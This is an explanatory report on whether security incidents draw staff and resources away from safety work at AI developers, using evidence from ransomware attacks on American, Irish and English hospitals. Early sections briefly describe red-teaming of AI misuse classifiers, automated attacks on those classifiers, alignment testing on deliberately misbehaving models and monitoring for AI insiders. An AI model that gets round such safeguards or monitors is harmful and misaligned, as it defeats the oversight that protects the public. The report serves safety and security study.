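# Whether security incidents take staff and resources away from safety work at AI developers: the evidence from hospital cyberattacks

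## How a security incident can take capacity away from safety work

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. They employ people to test the models for dangerous abilities and to keep them from doing harm. They also have to keep intruders out of their computers, and especially away from the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. When an intruder gets in, the developer has to find out what happened, repair the damage and tell the people affected. The staff and money for this could come from safety work or from other parts of the company.

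A security incident displaces work when staff skip it or finish it late because the incident took the people, tools, money or attention it needed. The two questions here are whether incidents displace the work of safety-critical staff (people whose absence stops or weakens safety work or, in a hospital, patient care) and whether that displacement does harm. A company can displace a lot of work without harm. For example, a two-week delay in testing a new model leaves the public no worse off if the release is delayed equally, but may leave the public worse off if the company keeps the original release date.

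There is little evidence from AI developers so far, and most of it is self-reported. After security incidents during model tests in July 2026, OpenAI began a review with outside advisers (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic says it paused some of its model evaluations (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Hospitals have a far longer history of cyberattacks, and researchers have measured how some of those attacks affected patients.

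### Core safety work and the people who do it

Core safety work at an AI developer consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, alignment research (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend), monitoring model behaviour, and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, a list of the company's past targets, gives examples. Before the company releases a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones, staff carry out an alignment assessment. They look for troubling patterns in the model's behaviour, inspect its internal workings where they can, and test their methods on models deliberately built to misbehave. Other staff attack the company's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests such as those for help with biological weapons, to find gaps before outsiders do. The company also pays outsiders to look for gaps through a bug bounty, which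 has had hundreds of participants.

Some of this work now needs computers more than people. In 2026 Anthropic built an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of classifiers. It took one to two days, while the bounty had taken weeks to months. This kind of work would stop if an incident took down the computers, but it might barely slow if the incident only tied up staff.

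Alignment assessments are more vulnerable to disruption. Under a goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer could let staff use a new model internally before its assessment was complete, as long as the assessment followed within a reasonable time. If an incident kept the assessors busy, staff would use the model for longer without a completed assessment, which could plausibly lead to harm.

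Security work and safety work overlap. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, names security, safeguards, alignment and policy as the areas where the company most needs to prepare. Security there means preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of models. But one goal, due by January 2027, cuts across the areas. It calls for central records of all critical AI development activities, with AI searching the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". An engineer who builds that system serves both security and safety. A transfer from a safety team to a security team should therefore count as a loss only if a particular assessment, safeguard or monitoring task stopped or slipped.

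### Outage attacks and confidentiality breaches

An outage attack stops systems from working. In a ransomware attack, for example, the attacker encrypts data with a key that only they know, then demands payment for the key. In a confidentiality breach, somebody sees or copies information while the systems keep working.

On a Saturday evening in November 2026, a cyberattack disabled computers and telephones at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest hospital on a French Caribbean island of about 380,000 people. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) described encrypted databases, inaccessible patient records, and couriers carrying paper between departments. The hospital postponed operations, cancelled a day's chemotherapy and suspended radiotherapy, but continued emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures.

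AI developers have also had outages, though milder ones. On November 8 and 9, 2023, OpenAI's services failed on and off under traffic that resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send requests at once to overwhelm a service. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) names four customer-facing services: ChatGPT, the interface through which other programs use the models, and two smaller products, Playground and Labs. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reports that in January 2025 the Chinese developer limited new sign-ups because of attacks on its services, while existing users could still log in. An attack could take a public chatbot offline without interrupting its maker's safety research, because the researchers do not obviously depend on the chatbot in the way clinicians depend on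 a hospital's record system.

The nearest French example of a confidentiality breach came in the same week as the Guadeloupe attack. Somebody used two email accounts at Bordeaux University Hospital to send mass emails to employees, and a hacking group threatened to publish medical records it claimed to have stolen. The hospital had not confirmed any theft when Antoniuk wrote. It restricted outside access to one server as a precaution and said patient care had not been disrupted.

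OpenAI had a breach of this kind in May 2026. A hacking group had inserted malicious code into TanStack, a free software library that many developers use. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reported that the code infected two OpenAI employees' devices and that the attackers copied credentials, which give access to other systems, from the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) said the company had found no evidence that user data was accessed or that its production systems or intellectual property were compromised.

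Many incidents both disrupt operations and expose data. In October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system cancelled clinic appointments and sent ambulances elsewhere during an incident that also involved a claimed theft of patient and employee data, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026). The distinction still matters because a theft of model weights would most likely breach only confidentiality, since the thief would take a copy and leave the original in place. Hospital data breaches are therefore a closer match than ransomware cases.

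### Five causes of displacement

A security incident can displace safety work by making tools unavailable, diverting staff to the response, leading to new controls that slow work, prompting precautionary pauses, or shifting money or management attention elsewhere. An incident may involve only one of these, so they are best considered separately.

The plainest way an incident reduces capacity is by taking away the tools staff use. The clinicians in Guadeloupe were at work, but they processed prescriptions by hand and collected laboratory results in person, so each task took longer. The equivalent for an AI developer would be losing computing clusters or the software that runs model tests.

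Responding to an incident means investigating, containing, repairing and reporting it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack* reports that OpenAI isolated the affected systems, ended login sessions and changed credentials. OpenAI also had to replace the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine. None of this displaces safety work if security engineers and outside contractors do all of it. How long a response takes is also hard to estimate. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* (Lee and Choi, 2021) cites a 2019 average across industries of 279 days to identify and contain a breach, but that includes the time before the breach is discovered, when nobody is responding to it.

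New security measures often stay in place after the repairs are finished. They change how staff do their ordinary work, for example by adding an approval, narrowing permissions or slowing logins. Each delay may be trivial, but together they can add up to a significant loss of time. OpenAI restricted parts of its process for deploying software. At American hospitals, as Lee and Choi explain, the federal Office for Civil Rights can require changes to computer systems and staff training that take years to complete.

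A precautionary pause is when an organisation stops work even though its systems still function. Bordeaux's restriction on one server was a small example. At an AI developer, a pause can interrupt core safety work, because testing a model for hacking ability is itself risky and so an obvious thing to suspend after an accident. Anthropic's pause in 2026 was of this kind.

A security incident can also use up money and management attention. Legal costs, fines and new security spending compete with other budgets, and executives who spend a month on a breach have less time for everything else. But alarm about security can also lead a developer to move people into safety work. Anthropic moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security in 2026, although that effort began before that summer's incidents.

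### Why hospitals serve as evidence

Researchers have many incidents to study. American health care organisations, including hospitals, insurers and doctors' practices, reported 329 data breaches to the federal health department in 2016 and 642 in 2020, according to a count that Lee and Choi cite. Federal law requires them to notify the department and the affected patients when a breach involves 500 or more people, and the department has published these reports in an online database since October 2009. The database omits smaller breaches, but a hospital cannot keep a large known breach out of it to avoid embarrassment.

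Hospitals also count their admissions and operations, and researchers can look up how long patients with chest pain waited for an ECG or how many heart attack patients died within 30 days. California publishes audited yearly accounts for about 450 hospitals. The outcomes of core safety work at AI developers are much harder to count. If a rushed test misses a dangerous ability in a model, nobody records the miss, at least until somebody uses that ability.

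### Comparing changes over time

Hospitals that suffer breaches differ from those that do not. In the California data that Lee and Choi used, teaching hospitals accounted for 61 per cent of the yearly records in the breached group and 7 per cent in the unbreached group. Comparing the two groups directly would mostly have meant comparing large teaching hospitals with small non-teaching ones. Difference-in-differences avoids this by comparing the change over time in affected organisations with the change in unaffected ones.

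Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of attacked hospitals treated 1,000 patients in the week before an attack and 880 in the week after it. The loss looks like 120 patients. But unaffected hospitals went from 700 to 670 over the same two weeks, perhaps because of a holiday. The estimate subtracts one change from the other:

(880 − 1,000) − (670 − 700) = −120 − (−30) = −90

By this estimate, the attack accounts for 90 of the 120 missing patients. An event study repeats this calculation for several periods before and after the event, always comparing them with the same reference period, here the week before the attack.

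| Week relative to the attack | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, attacked hospitals | 1,010 | 990 | 1,000 | 880 | 930 | 985 |
| Patients, unaffected hospitals | 710 | 690 | 700 | 670 | 680 | 695 |
| Gap between the groups | 300 | 300 | 300 | 210 | 250 | 290 |
| Change in the gap since week −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −90 | −50 | −10 |

The zeros on the left of the bottom row matter as much as the −90 because they show that the gap between the two groups was steady before the attack. This supports the assumption that the gap would have stayed steady without the attack, known as the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't prove it, because they can't observe what would have happened at the attacked hospitals without the attack. If the gap had been 340, 320 and 300 in the weeks before the attack, the attacked hospitals would already have been losing 20 patients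 a week relative to the others, and the attack would explain only about 70 of the 90.

The comparison group can also distort the estimate, because ambulances turned away from an attacked hospital take their patients to other hospitals. If 20 of those patients ended up in the "unaffected" hospitals, those hospitals would otherwise have treated 650 patients, not 670, and the true loss would again be 70.

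Lee and Choi used the same layout with years instead of weeks, from three years before a breach to three years after. Their outcome was productivity, which they measured as a hospital's operating revenue minus its spending on supplies and other material inputs. They also adjusted for each hospital's lasting traits and for whatever affected all hospitals in a given year.

### Findings for and against displacement

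In the hospital data, evidence for displacement would be a drop in patients treated, or a rise in waiting times, that begins with the incident and does not appear in the comparison group. A sudden drop that fades as the systems return suggests that lost tools were the cause, while a slow and lasting decline fits post-incident controls better. Harm needs separate evidence, such as more deaths among comparable patients. The patients must be comparable because if an attacked hospital sends its milder cases elsewhere, its death rate rises even when its care is as good as before.

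Finding no change after a breach would count against displacement only if the study could have detected a loss. Lee and Choi had only 31 yearly records that included a breach, and they acknowledge that this limited their precision. Their outcome measure could also miss many losses, since a hospital can keep its revenue steady while its nurses work more slowly or its patients wait longer.

No such comparison is available for AI developers, because there are few of them and they don't publish weekly counts of safety tests. The best substitute is a case where a developer misses a deadline it had committed to and explains why. If a company said it postponed a model assessment because the assessors were handling a breach, that would be strong evidence that security incidents take staff away from safety work. A record of safety teams staying out of the response and delivering on time would be evidence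 against it. The absence of such reports would show little either way, because companies choose most of what they disclose.

On May 5, 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of an experimental security project from May 15 to September 30 because it had decided to put the resources into a broad hardening of its systems. It judged that the safety benefits of the change outweighed the delay. This is a documented case of a shift in resources delaying a project, but it does not count as an incident displacing core safety work, because Anthropic did not name an incident as the reason and the delayed project was security research.

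## Ransomware at American hospitals and its effect on patients

Between 2016 and 2021, criminals used ransomware against 163 American hospitals in 74 attacks. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) used insurance records to measure the effects on patients. The hospitals treated far fewer people for two or three weeks, and patients already admitted when an attack began became more likely to die in the hospital. Other researchers have found a similar drop in patient numbers in California and have studied the nearby hospitals that took in diverted ambulances.

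### The attacks and the comparison hospitals

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay built the Tracking Healthcare Ransomware Events and Traits (THREAT) database because the federal breach database mixes ransomware with other breaches, such as misplaced laptops and staff looking at records without permission. According to an earlier draft of their paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, they combined the federal reports with private data from HackNotice, a company that monitors cyber threats. They then searched news coverage and public statements for signs of disruption, such as diverted ambulances, cancelled operations or record systems out of use. THREAT lists 374 attacks on health care providers of all kinds, including 74 on hospitals. It may lean towards more disruptive attacks, because it could still miss those that exposed few records and drew no press.

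The researchers linked the list to Medicare claims from 2016 to 2021 by each hospital's Medicare identification number. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The researchers had all the claims from its traditional fee-for-service branch, in which the government pays hospitals and doctors for each service. The claims show when and why a patient entered hospital and whether the patient left alive. They don't cover people with other insurance.

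Jeff Tully, a physician who co-wrote one of the studies of neighbouring hospitals, told Michigan Public (2023) that an attack can damage the systems hospitals use to track patient care. This problem affects most research on these attacks. Claims also avoid it, because the government keeps them and an attacker can't encrypt them. But they would omit any visit that a disrupted hospital never billed for.

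The researchers used two comparison groups. The main one consists of matched hospitals in the same state that had no attack. They are all outside the attacked hospital's referral region, the area whose patients tend to use the same hospitals for specialised care, because nearby hospitals would take in diverted ambulances. The groups still differed after matching. Neprash and colleagues report that in 2019 the 148 attacked hospitals averaged 3,334 Medicare admissions, against 2,775 at the 873 matched hospitals. In-hospital mortality was 3.1 per cent at the attacked hospitals and 2.7 per cent at the matched ones. A difference-in-differences estimate removes such differences if they stay constant over time.

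The second group consists of hospitals whose own attack came at least five weeks later. Attackers eventually chose these hospitals too, so using them for comparison addresses the concern that victims differ from other hospitals. The method relies on the timing of attacks being close to random. The researchers tested this with ten measures from the week before each attack, including admissions, revenue and death rates, and none predicted when in the year the attack came. However, the attacks were concentrated in 2020 and 2021, which left few future victims to compare with hospitals attacked later.

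### The fall in patient numbers

Emergency visits, admissions and outpatient visits each fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave and colleagues note that the average drop was more than half the drop at American hospitals in the first month of the COVID-19 pandemic.

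Ambulances brought 26 per cent fewer patients to the emergency department. Unplanned admissions accounted for the entire fall in admissions, which fits with hospitals turning ambulances away. The share of admissions for heart attack, stroke or sepsis dropped by 1.7 percentage points from its normal 14.8 per cent, so some of the most urgent cases went elsewhere.

Medicare revenue fell by 19 to 41 per cent, depending on the setting, which was more than the fall in patient numbers. Medicare fixes its prices, so hospitals must have either done less for each patient or treated simpler cases. McGlave and colleagues think they did less, because the systems behind services such as imaging and drug infusions were down. Among outpatient services, imaging revenue fell the most, by 44 per cent.

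The effects of individual attacks varied widely around these averages. Nearly 75 per cent of ransomware attacks on hospitals affected patient care in some way, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Patients may not have noticed the other attacks.

Another study with the THREAT database and the same kind of Medicare claims, *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), separated rural from urban hospitals. The first-week falls were:

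| | Rural hospitals | Urban hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient admissions | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| Outpatient visits | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| Emergency visits | 10.0% | 19.3% |

The researchers consider the two sets of effects comparable. But the nearest hospital still working was four to seven times further away for the rural hospitals that were attacked, in both distance and travel time. That might explain why rural emergency departments kept more of their patients. The greater distance also means that an equal drop in visits could do more harm in rural areas.

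Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, used California state data on emergency visits and admissions, which are not limited to Medicare patients. They identified eight disruptive attacks on 15 hospitals between 2014 and 2020. In the week before an attack, these hospitals averaged 741 emergency visits and 182 admissions each, according to Drug Topics' *The Effect of Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals and Adjacent Health Systems*. Both fell by about 8 per cent in the first week and by 16 to 17 per cent in the second, the low point, when an average hospital lost about 120 emergency visits and 30 admissions. Visits and admissions took up to eight weeks to recover.

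The low point came later than in the Medicare data, and the recovery was slower. With only eight attacks, one or two long outages could explain both differences. Abouk and Powell also excluded one attack that caused no disruption, which they acknowledge may modestly overstate the harm, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare ransomware attacks lead to uptick in ED visits at nearby hospitals*. Even so, two independent data sources show that an attacked hospital temporarily loses roughly a sixth to a quarter of its patients.

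### Deaths among patients already in hospital

A hospital that turns ambulances away ends up with a different mix of patients, so the researchers concentrated on those who were already in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack. The hospital had admitted these patients before it knew about the attack, so it could not have selected them in response.

The researchers compared patients who were in hospital when the attack began with patients who had entered the same hospital during the previous five weeks and whose stay had ended before the attack. People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than people who have already gone home, so the researchers also measured the gap between these two groups at the comparison hospitals and subtracted it from the gap at the attacked hospitals.

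With adjustment for the calendar alone, patients still in a matched hospital on the day of the attack had a death rate 27.7 per 1,000 higher than patients whose stay had ended. At the attacked hospitals the gap was 39.5 per 1,000. The difference between the gaps is the estimated effect of the attack:

39.5 − 27.7 = 11.8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients

Neprash and colleagues then adjusted for age, sex, race, chronic illnesses, time in intensive care, severity of the diagnosis and other factors. This removed the gap at the matched hospitals, so these factors explain why patients still in hospital normally die more often. But the estimated effect of the attack remained, at 12.7 extra deaths per 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval about 4 to 21, calculated from the published standard error). The estimate is 14.0 (about 5 to 23) when the comparison group is the hospitals attacked later.

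The intervals are wide even though the samples are large (278,301 admissions with the matched hospitals and 1,438,350 with the hospitals attacked later). Patients caught in the same attack share its circumstances, so the estimate's precision depends mostly on the number of attacks, and there were only 74.

The abstract gives the result as a 34 to 38 per cent rise in mortality, which is the number of extra deaths divided by the average death rate of everyone in the sample, about 37 per 1,000. Patients who are still in hospital on a given day have a higher death rate than that average even without an attack. Adding the gap of 27.7 to the average, their normal rate could be as high as 65 per 1,000, in which case the attack raised it by about a fifth rather than a third. The absolute figure of 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients is safer to use because it doesn't depend on the choice of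 baseline.

Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that the results, then still in draft, could change in peer review, and they did. The draft's main estimate was 7.7 extra deaths per 1,000, a rise of about 21 per cent, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The table gives the estimates from both versions, with intervals calculated from the standard errors.

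| Version | Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Same state, unmatched | 7.7 | −0.5 to 15.9 |
| Draft | Attacked later | 12.3 | 3.1 to 21.5 |
| Published | Same state, matched | 12.7 | 4.1 to 21.3 |
| Published | Attacked later | 14.0 | 5.2 to 22.8 |
| Published, without the two largest attacks | Same state, matched | 11.5 | −0.3 to 23.3 |
| Published, without the two largest attacks | Attacked later | 12.6 | 1.4 to 23.8 |

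The main change was to the comparison group, which in the draft included general hospitals across the state outside the attacked hospital's region. The published paper kept only the matched ones. This cut the sample from 1.7 million admissions to under 300,000 and probably explains most of the increase. The result deserves some caution because it changes by two thirds depending on the comparison group. However, the estimate based on hospitals attacked later did not depend on the matching, and it was already 12.3 in the draft.

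The last two rows show the estimates without the attacks on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack health system, which each disabled many hospitals at once, to test whether these large incidents account for the result. The estimates barely change, but the intervals widen, and one now just includes zero.

Two other checks support the view that the attacks caused the deaths. McGlave and colleagues looked separately at the 31 attacks in which, according to news reports, hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care. They found 13 to 19 extra deaths per 1,000 in these attacks, compared with 8 to 12 for all attacks in the same draft, as one would expect if disruption caused the deaths. They also found a smaller rise, of 4 to 5 per 1,000, among patients who entered an attacked hospital during the first week of the attack, but this is harder to interpret because the hospital had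 by then changed which patients it took.

In the draft, Black patients had about 22 extra deaths per 1,000, well above the figure for all patients. McGlave and colleagues cite other research in which Black patients fared worse than white patients when hospitals were under strain.

Deaths within 30 days, which include deaths after patients leave hospital, are the hardest result to reconcile with the rise in hospital deaths. If an attack kills people who would otherwise have lived, this rate should rise too. In the draft it rose by only 1.7 per 1,000 with one comparison group and 2.9 with the other, and neither rise was statistically significant. The attacks may mostly have hastened deaths that were a few weeks away, or kept dying patients in hospital who would otherwise have gone home or to a hospice. The measurement may also have been too imprecise to tell. The intervals run from about −8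 to 12 and from −8 to 13, so they are consistent with no effect and with a rise as large as the one in hospital. Ransomware very probably increased deaths in hospital, but it is less clear how many years of life patients lost.

### The load on neighbouring hospitals

McGlave and colleagues counted patients across whole referral regions as well as at the attacked hospitals. The number of emergency visits in a region did not fall during an attack, so other hospitals must have taken in nearly all the emergency patients the attacked hospital lost. This also largely settles the doubt about unbilled visits, because other hospitals billed for the missing patients. Only about 4 per cent of American hospitals had an attack between 2016 and 2021, but McGlave and colleagues estimate that attacks affected a quarter of hospital markets.

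In California, emergency departments near an attacked hospital were busier for four weeks, with visits up by just over 7 per cent at the peak in the third week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* (2024). In the study, Abouk and Powell compared 17 nearby hospitals, most of them within four miles, with 20 others further away in the same service areas. They found no significant change in admissions at the nearby hospitals.

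The most detailed account comes from San Diego. On the evening of May 1, 2021, ransomware infected Scripps Health, whose four hospitals handle about a quarter of the region's inpatients. Staff lost access to electronic records and imaging systems and went back to paper, and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied the emergency departments of two nearby University of California hospitals, where the computers worked throughout.

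| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 6,114 | 7,039 | 6,704 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median total stay, patients admitted to hospital | 10.2 hours | 13.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
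| Stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

Visits rose by 15 per cent and ambulance arrivals by 35 per cent. The number of patients who gave up and left more than doubled, from 2.6 to 5.1 per cent of visits. Yet stroke patients got their scans as quickly as before, even though there were twice as many of them. The staff seem to have protected the most urgent work, so that the extra load fell on less urgent patients, including those who left. Dameff and colleagues found no significant rise in patients returning to the emergency department within seven days, but they did not follow up those who left, some of whom may have come to harm.

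The study has no comparison group, and comparing visits during the attack only with those before it seems to exaggerate the effect. In the weeks after the attack, when Scripps had recovered, visits were still 10 per cent above the April level. Part of this may have been a lingering effect of the attack, but seasonal change could also have raised the numbers. Compared with the average of the periods before and after, visits during the attack were up by about 10 per cent and ambulance arrivals by about 29 per cent, which is still a substantial extra load for hospitals that had not been attacked. Dameff and colleagues had no data from the region's two other large health systems, so they could not say how much of the load those systems took.

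Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, studied cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals over the same twelve weeks. There were 21 before the attack, 38 during it and 19 afterwards. In May the hospitals recorded 41, compared with 27 forecast from four years of earlier data. Most of the extra patients' hearts had stopped before they reached hospital. Ambulance crews saw no significant increase in cardiac arrests across the county, so the extra patients would probably have gone to Scripps in normal times.

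Those patients' outcomes are more worrying. Before the attack, 4 of 10 people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital survived with good or only moderately impaired brain function. During the attack, 1 of 22 did, and afterwards, 5 of 12. The periods before and after together give 9 of 22, and the difference between that and 1 of 22 would be hard to attribute to chance alone.

It is much less certain that the attack was the reason. Pham and colleagues suggest that diverted ambulances took longer to reach a hospital, but they call this speculative because they lacked complete data on journey times. They also didn't know how often a bystander had started resuscitation. They also suggest that overcrowding may have made care in the hospital worse. The patients may have differed too. Patients with a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can treat have better odds, and they made up 21 per cent of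 all the cardiac arrests during the attack, against 33 per cent before and 47 per cent after. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few patients, a real difference could also fail to reach significance.

In national data, Neprash and colleagues estimated that deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals rose by 1.3 per 1,000 across the referral region, with an interval from about −2 to 4. This rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the one at the attacked hospitals. The San Diego result is consistent with this because cardiac arrests are a tiny fraction of admissions, and few attacks disable a quarter of a region's hospital capacity for a month. Neighbouring hospitals seem able to handle a typical attack without a measurable rise in deaths, but a large one may harm the few patients who need treatment within minutes.

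### Which cause of displacement the data identify

The ransomware studies give strong evidence that losing tools displaces work. Patient numbers drop in the week the systems fail and recover within weeks, and the services that rely most on computers, such as imaging, are disrupted most. Many of these attacks also exposed patient data, but data theft alone would not cause emergency department visits to fall for three weeks and then recover.

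Hospitals probably caused some of the lost capacity themselves, as a precaution. When the hospital chain Ascension noticed unusual activity on its network in 2024, it locked down several of its own systems and switched to downtime procedures across 14 states, Fierce Healthcare reported. Claims records don't show whether an attacker disabled a scanner or the hospital disconnected it to stop the infection from spreading, so the studies measure the combined effect of the attacks and the precautions.

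Ransomware attacks are a poor guide to the slower effects of security incidents. Neprash and colleagues followed hospitals for about five weeks after an attack, which is too short to see new security procedures reduce productivity or a budget cut take effect. McGlave and colleagues estimated that the average hospital lost about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66 per cent of a year's income, not counting any spending on investigators and lawyers. That matters to hospitals with thin profit margins, but we can't tell from the claims data what the hospitals went without as a result. Breaches in which no system stopped working are better for studying these slower effects.

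The data are even less informative about whether hospitals moved staff to the response. McGlave and colleagues counted the clinicians who provided services each week and found no difference in that number between attacked and comparison hospitals. This is weak evidence against a mass transfer of doctors to other duties, because a doctor who treated two patients that week counts the same as one who treated forty. The people who rebuild a hospital's network are also mostly technicians and contractors, who don't appear in Medicare claims.

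McGlave and colleagues compare the rise in deaths during ransomware attacks with the rise other economists found during nurses' strikes. A ransomware attack takes away equipment but leaves the staff in place, so the similar results suggest that losing tools can be as dangerous as losing people. Finding out whether an attack also pulls hospital staff away from their usual work would take rosters, time sheets or accounts from the staff themselves, such as those from the attacks on the Irish and English health services.

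## Attacks on public health services in Ireland and England

In May 2021, ransomware shut down the computer systems of Ireland's public health service, and staff needed more than four months to restore them. Investigators later interviewed the people involved and read the minutes of their meetings. Unlike insurance claims, their review therefore covers who stopped their usual work to deal with the attack. Two attacks on England's National Health Service (NHS) are useful comparisons. The WannaCry virus of 2017 stopped spreading within a day, and researchers found no measurable rise in deaths. In 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals, and disrupted hospitals they had not attacked directly.

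### The first ten days in Ireland

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, which include 54 acute hospitals. About 130,000 people work for it or for organisations it funds. Its central IT office had about 350 staff, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board. The HSE had only about 15 full-time cybersecurity posts, mostly held by people with a general IT background.

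The attackers ran their ransomware at about 1 a.m. on Friday, May 14. Hospitals began reporting encrypted systems at 2:50. At 5:10 the HSE's network specialists held their first call and decided to cut the national health network's connections. The National Crisis Management Team, which had gained practice during the COVID-19 pandemic, met at 8:30. By 10:00 the HSE had switched off all its systems, and by 10:30 it had called in the police, the National Cyber Security Centre and a specialist firm.

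On Saturday, senior managers set up a war room in another company's office in Dublin. By Tuesday they saw that nobody was coordinating all the teams, and they asked the Irish Defence Forces for help. Soldiers set up a system for sharing information, which let the HSE's own staff concentrate more on repairs. On Wednesday, the sixth day, the chief information officer and others saw a risk of burnout. Occupational health staff came to the war room to check on the responders, and managers introduced rotas.

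The attackers posted a decryption tool on Thursday, although the HSE and the Irish government had refused to pay. On Friday the response moved to a conference centre that also offered accommodation, and from May 22 the teams focused on recovery.

Clinical leaders also joined the response, telling hospitals to limit care to emergency, urgent and time-critical cases. A group of clinical and operations managers advised on which systems to restore first. The HSE had no complete list of its applications ranked by importance, so IT staff had started with seven from a list they kept for a European security law. The HSE did not formally base the order of repairs on patient care until the eleventh day.

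### Clinicians on paper and people assigned to the response

On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Emergency care continued, but radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Staff wrote laboratory requests by hand, carried them to the laboratory and brought back the results. One surgeon telephoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation. Staff at another hospital could not see its appointments, so they relied on patients to bring their letters.

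These clinicians were still doing clinical work, but more slowly and with a greater risk of error. PwC does not estimate how many people this affected or how much time they lost. It also could not measure harm to patients, because hospitals had a backlog of paper records, no national waiting-list figures came out for June 2021, and COVID-19 was disrupting care at the same time.

The response drew on far fewer people, most of them technical. PwC gives no headcount, but even if everyone in the central IT office had worked on the response full time, they would have been only about 0.3 per cent of the workforce. Some hospitals had their own IT teams, and contractors, software suppliers and soldiers also helped. Nothing in PwC's account suggests that large numbers of doctors or nurses left patient care to work on the response.

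Technical staff at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) were hard to replace. PwC found that the HSE relied heavily on a few IT specialists whose knowledge had not been fully written down, and that this probably lengthened the recovery. Bringing in outside help only partly solved the problem, because insiders spent a lot of time explaining the health service to the newcomers. Some key staff had so many coordination meetings that they struggled to attend them all and also make repairs. Hospitals with few IT staff of their own had to wait for the central office. The response took few clinicians away from patients, but the shortage of specialists kept clinicians working on paper for longer.

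Exhaustion also affected many staff outside the war room. The attack came after four waves of COVID-19, and some staff had just returned, already tired, from pandemic duties. Administrative staff also had to deal with frustrated and sometimes aggressive patients. PwC warned that chronic stress could lead to burnout and clinical errors, but it reported no measurements of either.

### Four months of repairs

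The table shows how much the HSE had restored after each month, by PwC's account.

| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community applications restored | Business applications restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% | 64% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% | 79% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

By September 21 the HSE had recovered 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Recovery would probably have taken much longer without the attackers' decryption tool, because the HSE had designed its backups to restore single systems.

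These percentages understate the disruption that remained. Some applications that the HSE counted as restored did not yet work, because they relied on systems that were still down. Email problems also continued. The service desk received more than 38,000 requests about email between the attack and September 21, over half of them after July 20, by which time staff had decrypted 94 per cent of the servers.

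Hospitals then had to process the paper records. They had given some patients temporary record numbers, which had to be matched to existing files, and some hospitals hired extra people to type in handwritten notes. PwC expected some of the records to be incomplete, duplicated or wrong. The work was still going on when PwC reported in December 2021.

The HSE also expected its IT operating budget to rise from €82 million in 2021 to €140 million in 2022, and its IT capital budget from €120 million to €130 million. The combined increase of €68 million was about 0.3 per cent of the HSE's total budget of nearly €22 billion, and some of it may have been unrelated to the attack. PwC thought the full programme of improvements would cost far more over several years.

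That programme would also need clinicians. PwC advised the HSE to budget for releasing clinical experts from their usual work and for staff to cover it. Improvements after an incident can therefore take more clinical time than the emergency response did. This need not reduce patient care if the HSE can find and pay for the covering staff.

### WannaCry and the deaths that did not appear

On Friday, May 12, 2017, WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch that stopped the virus from spreading.

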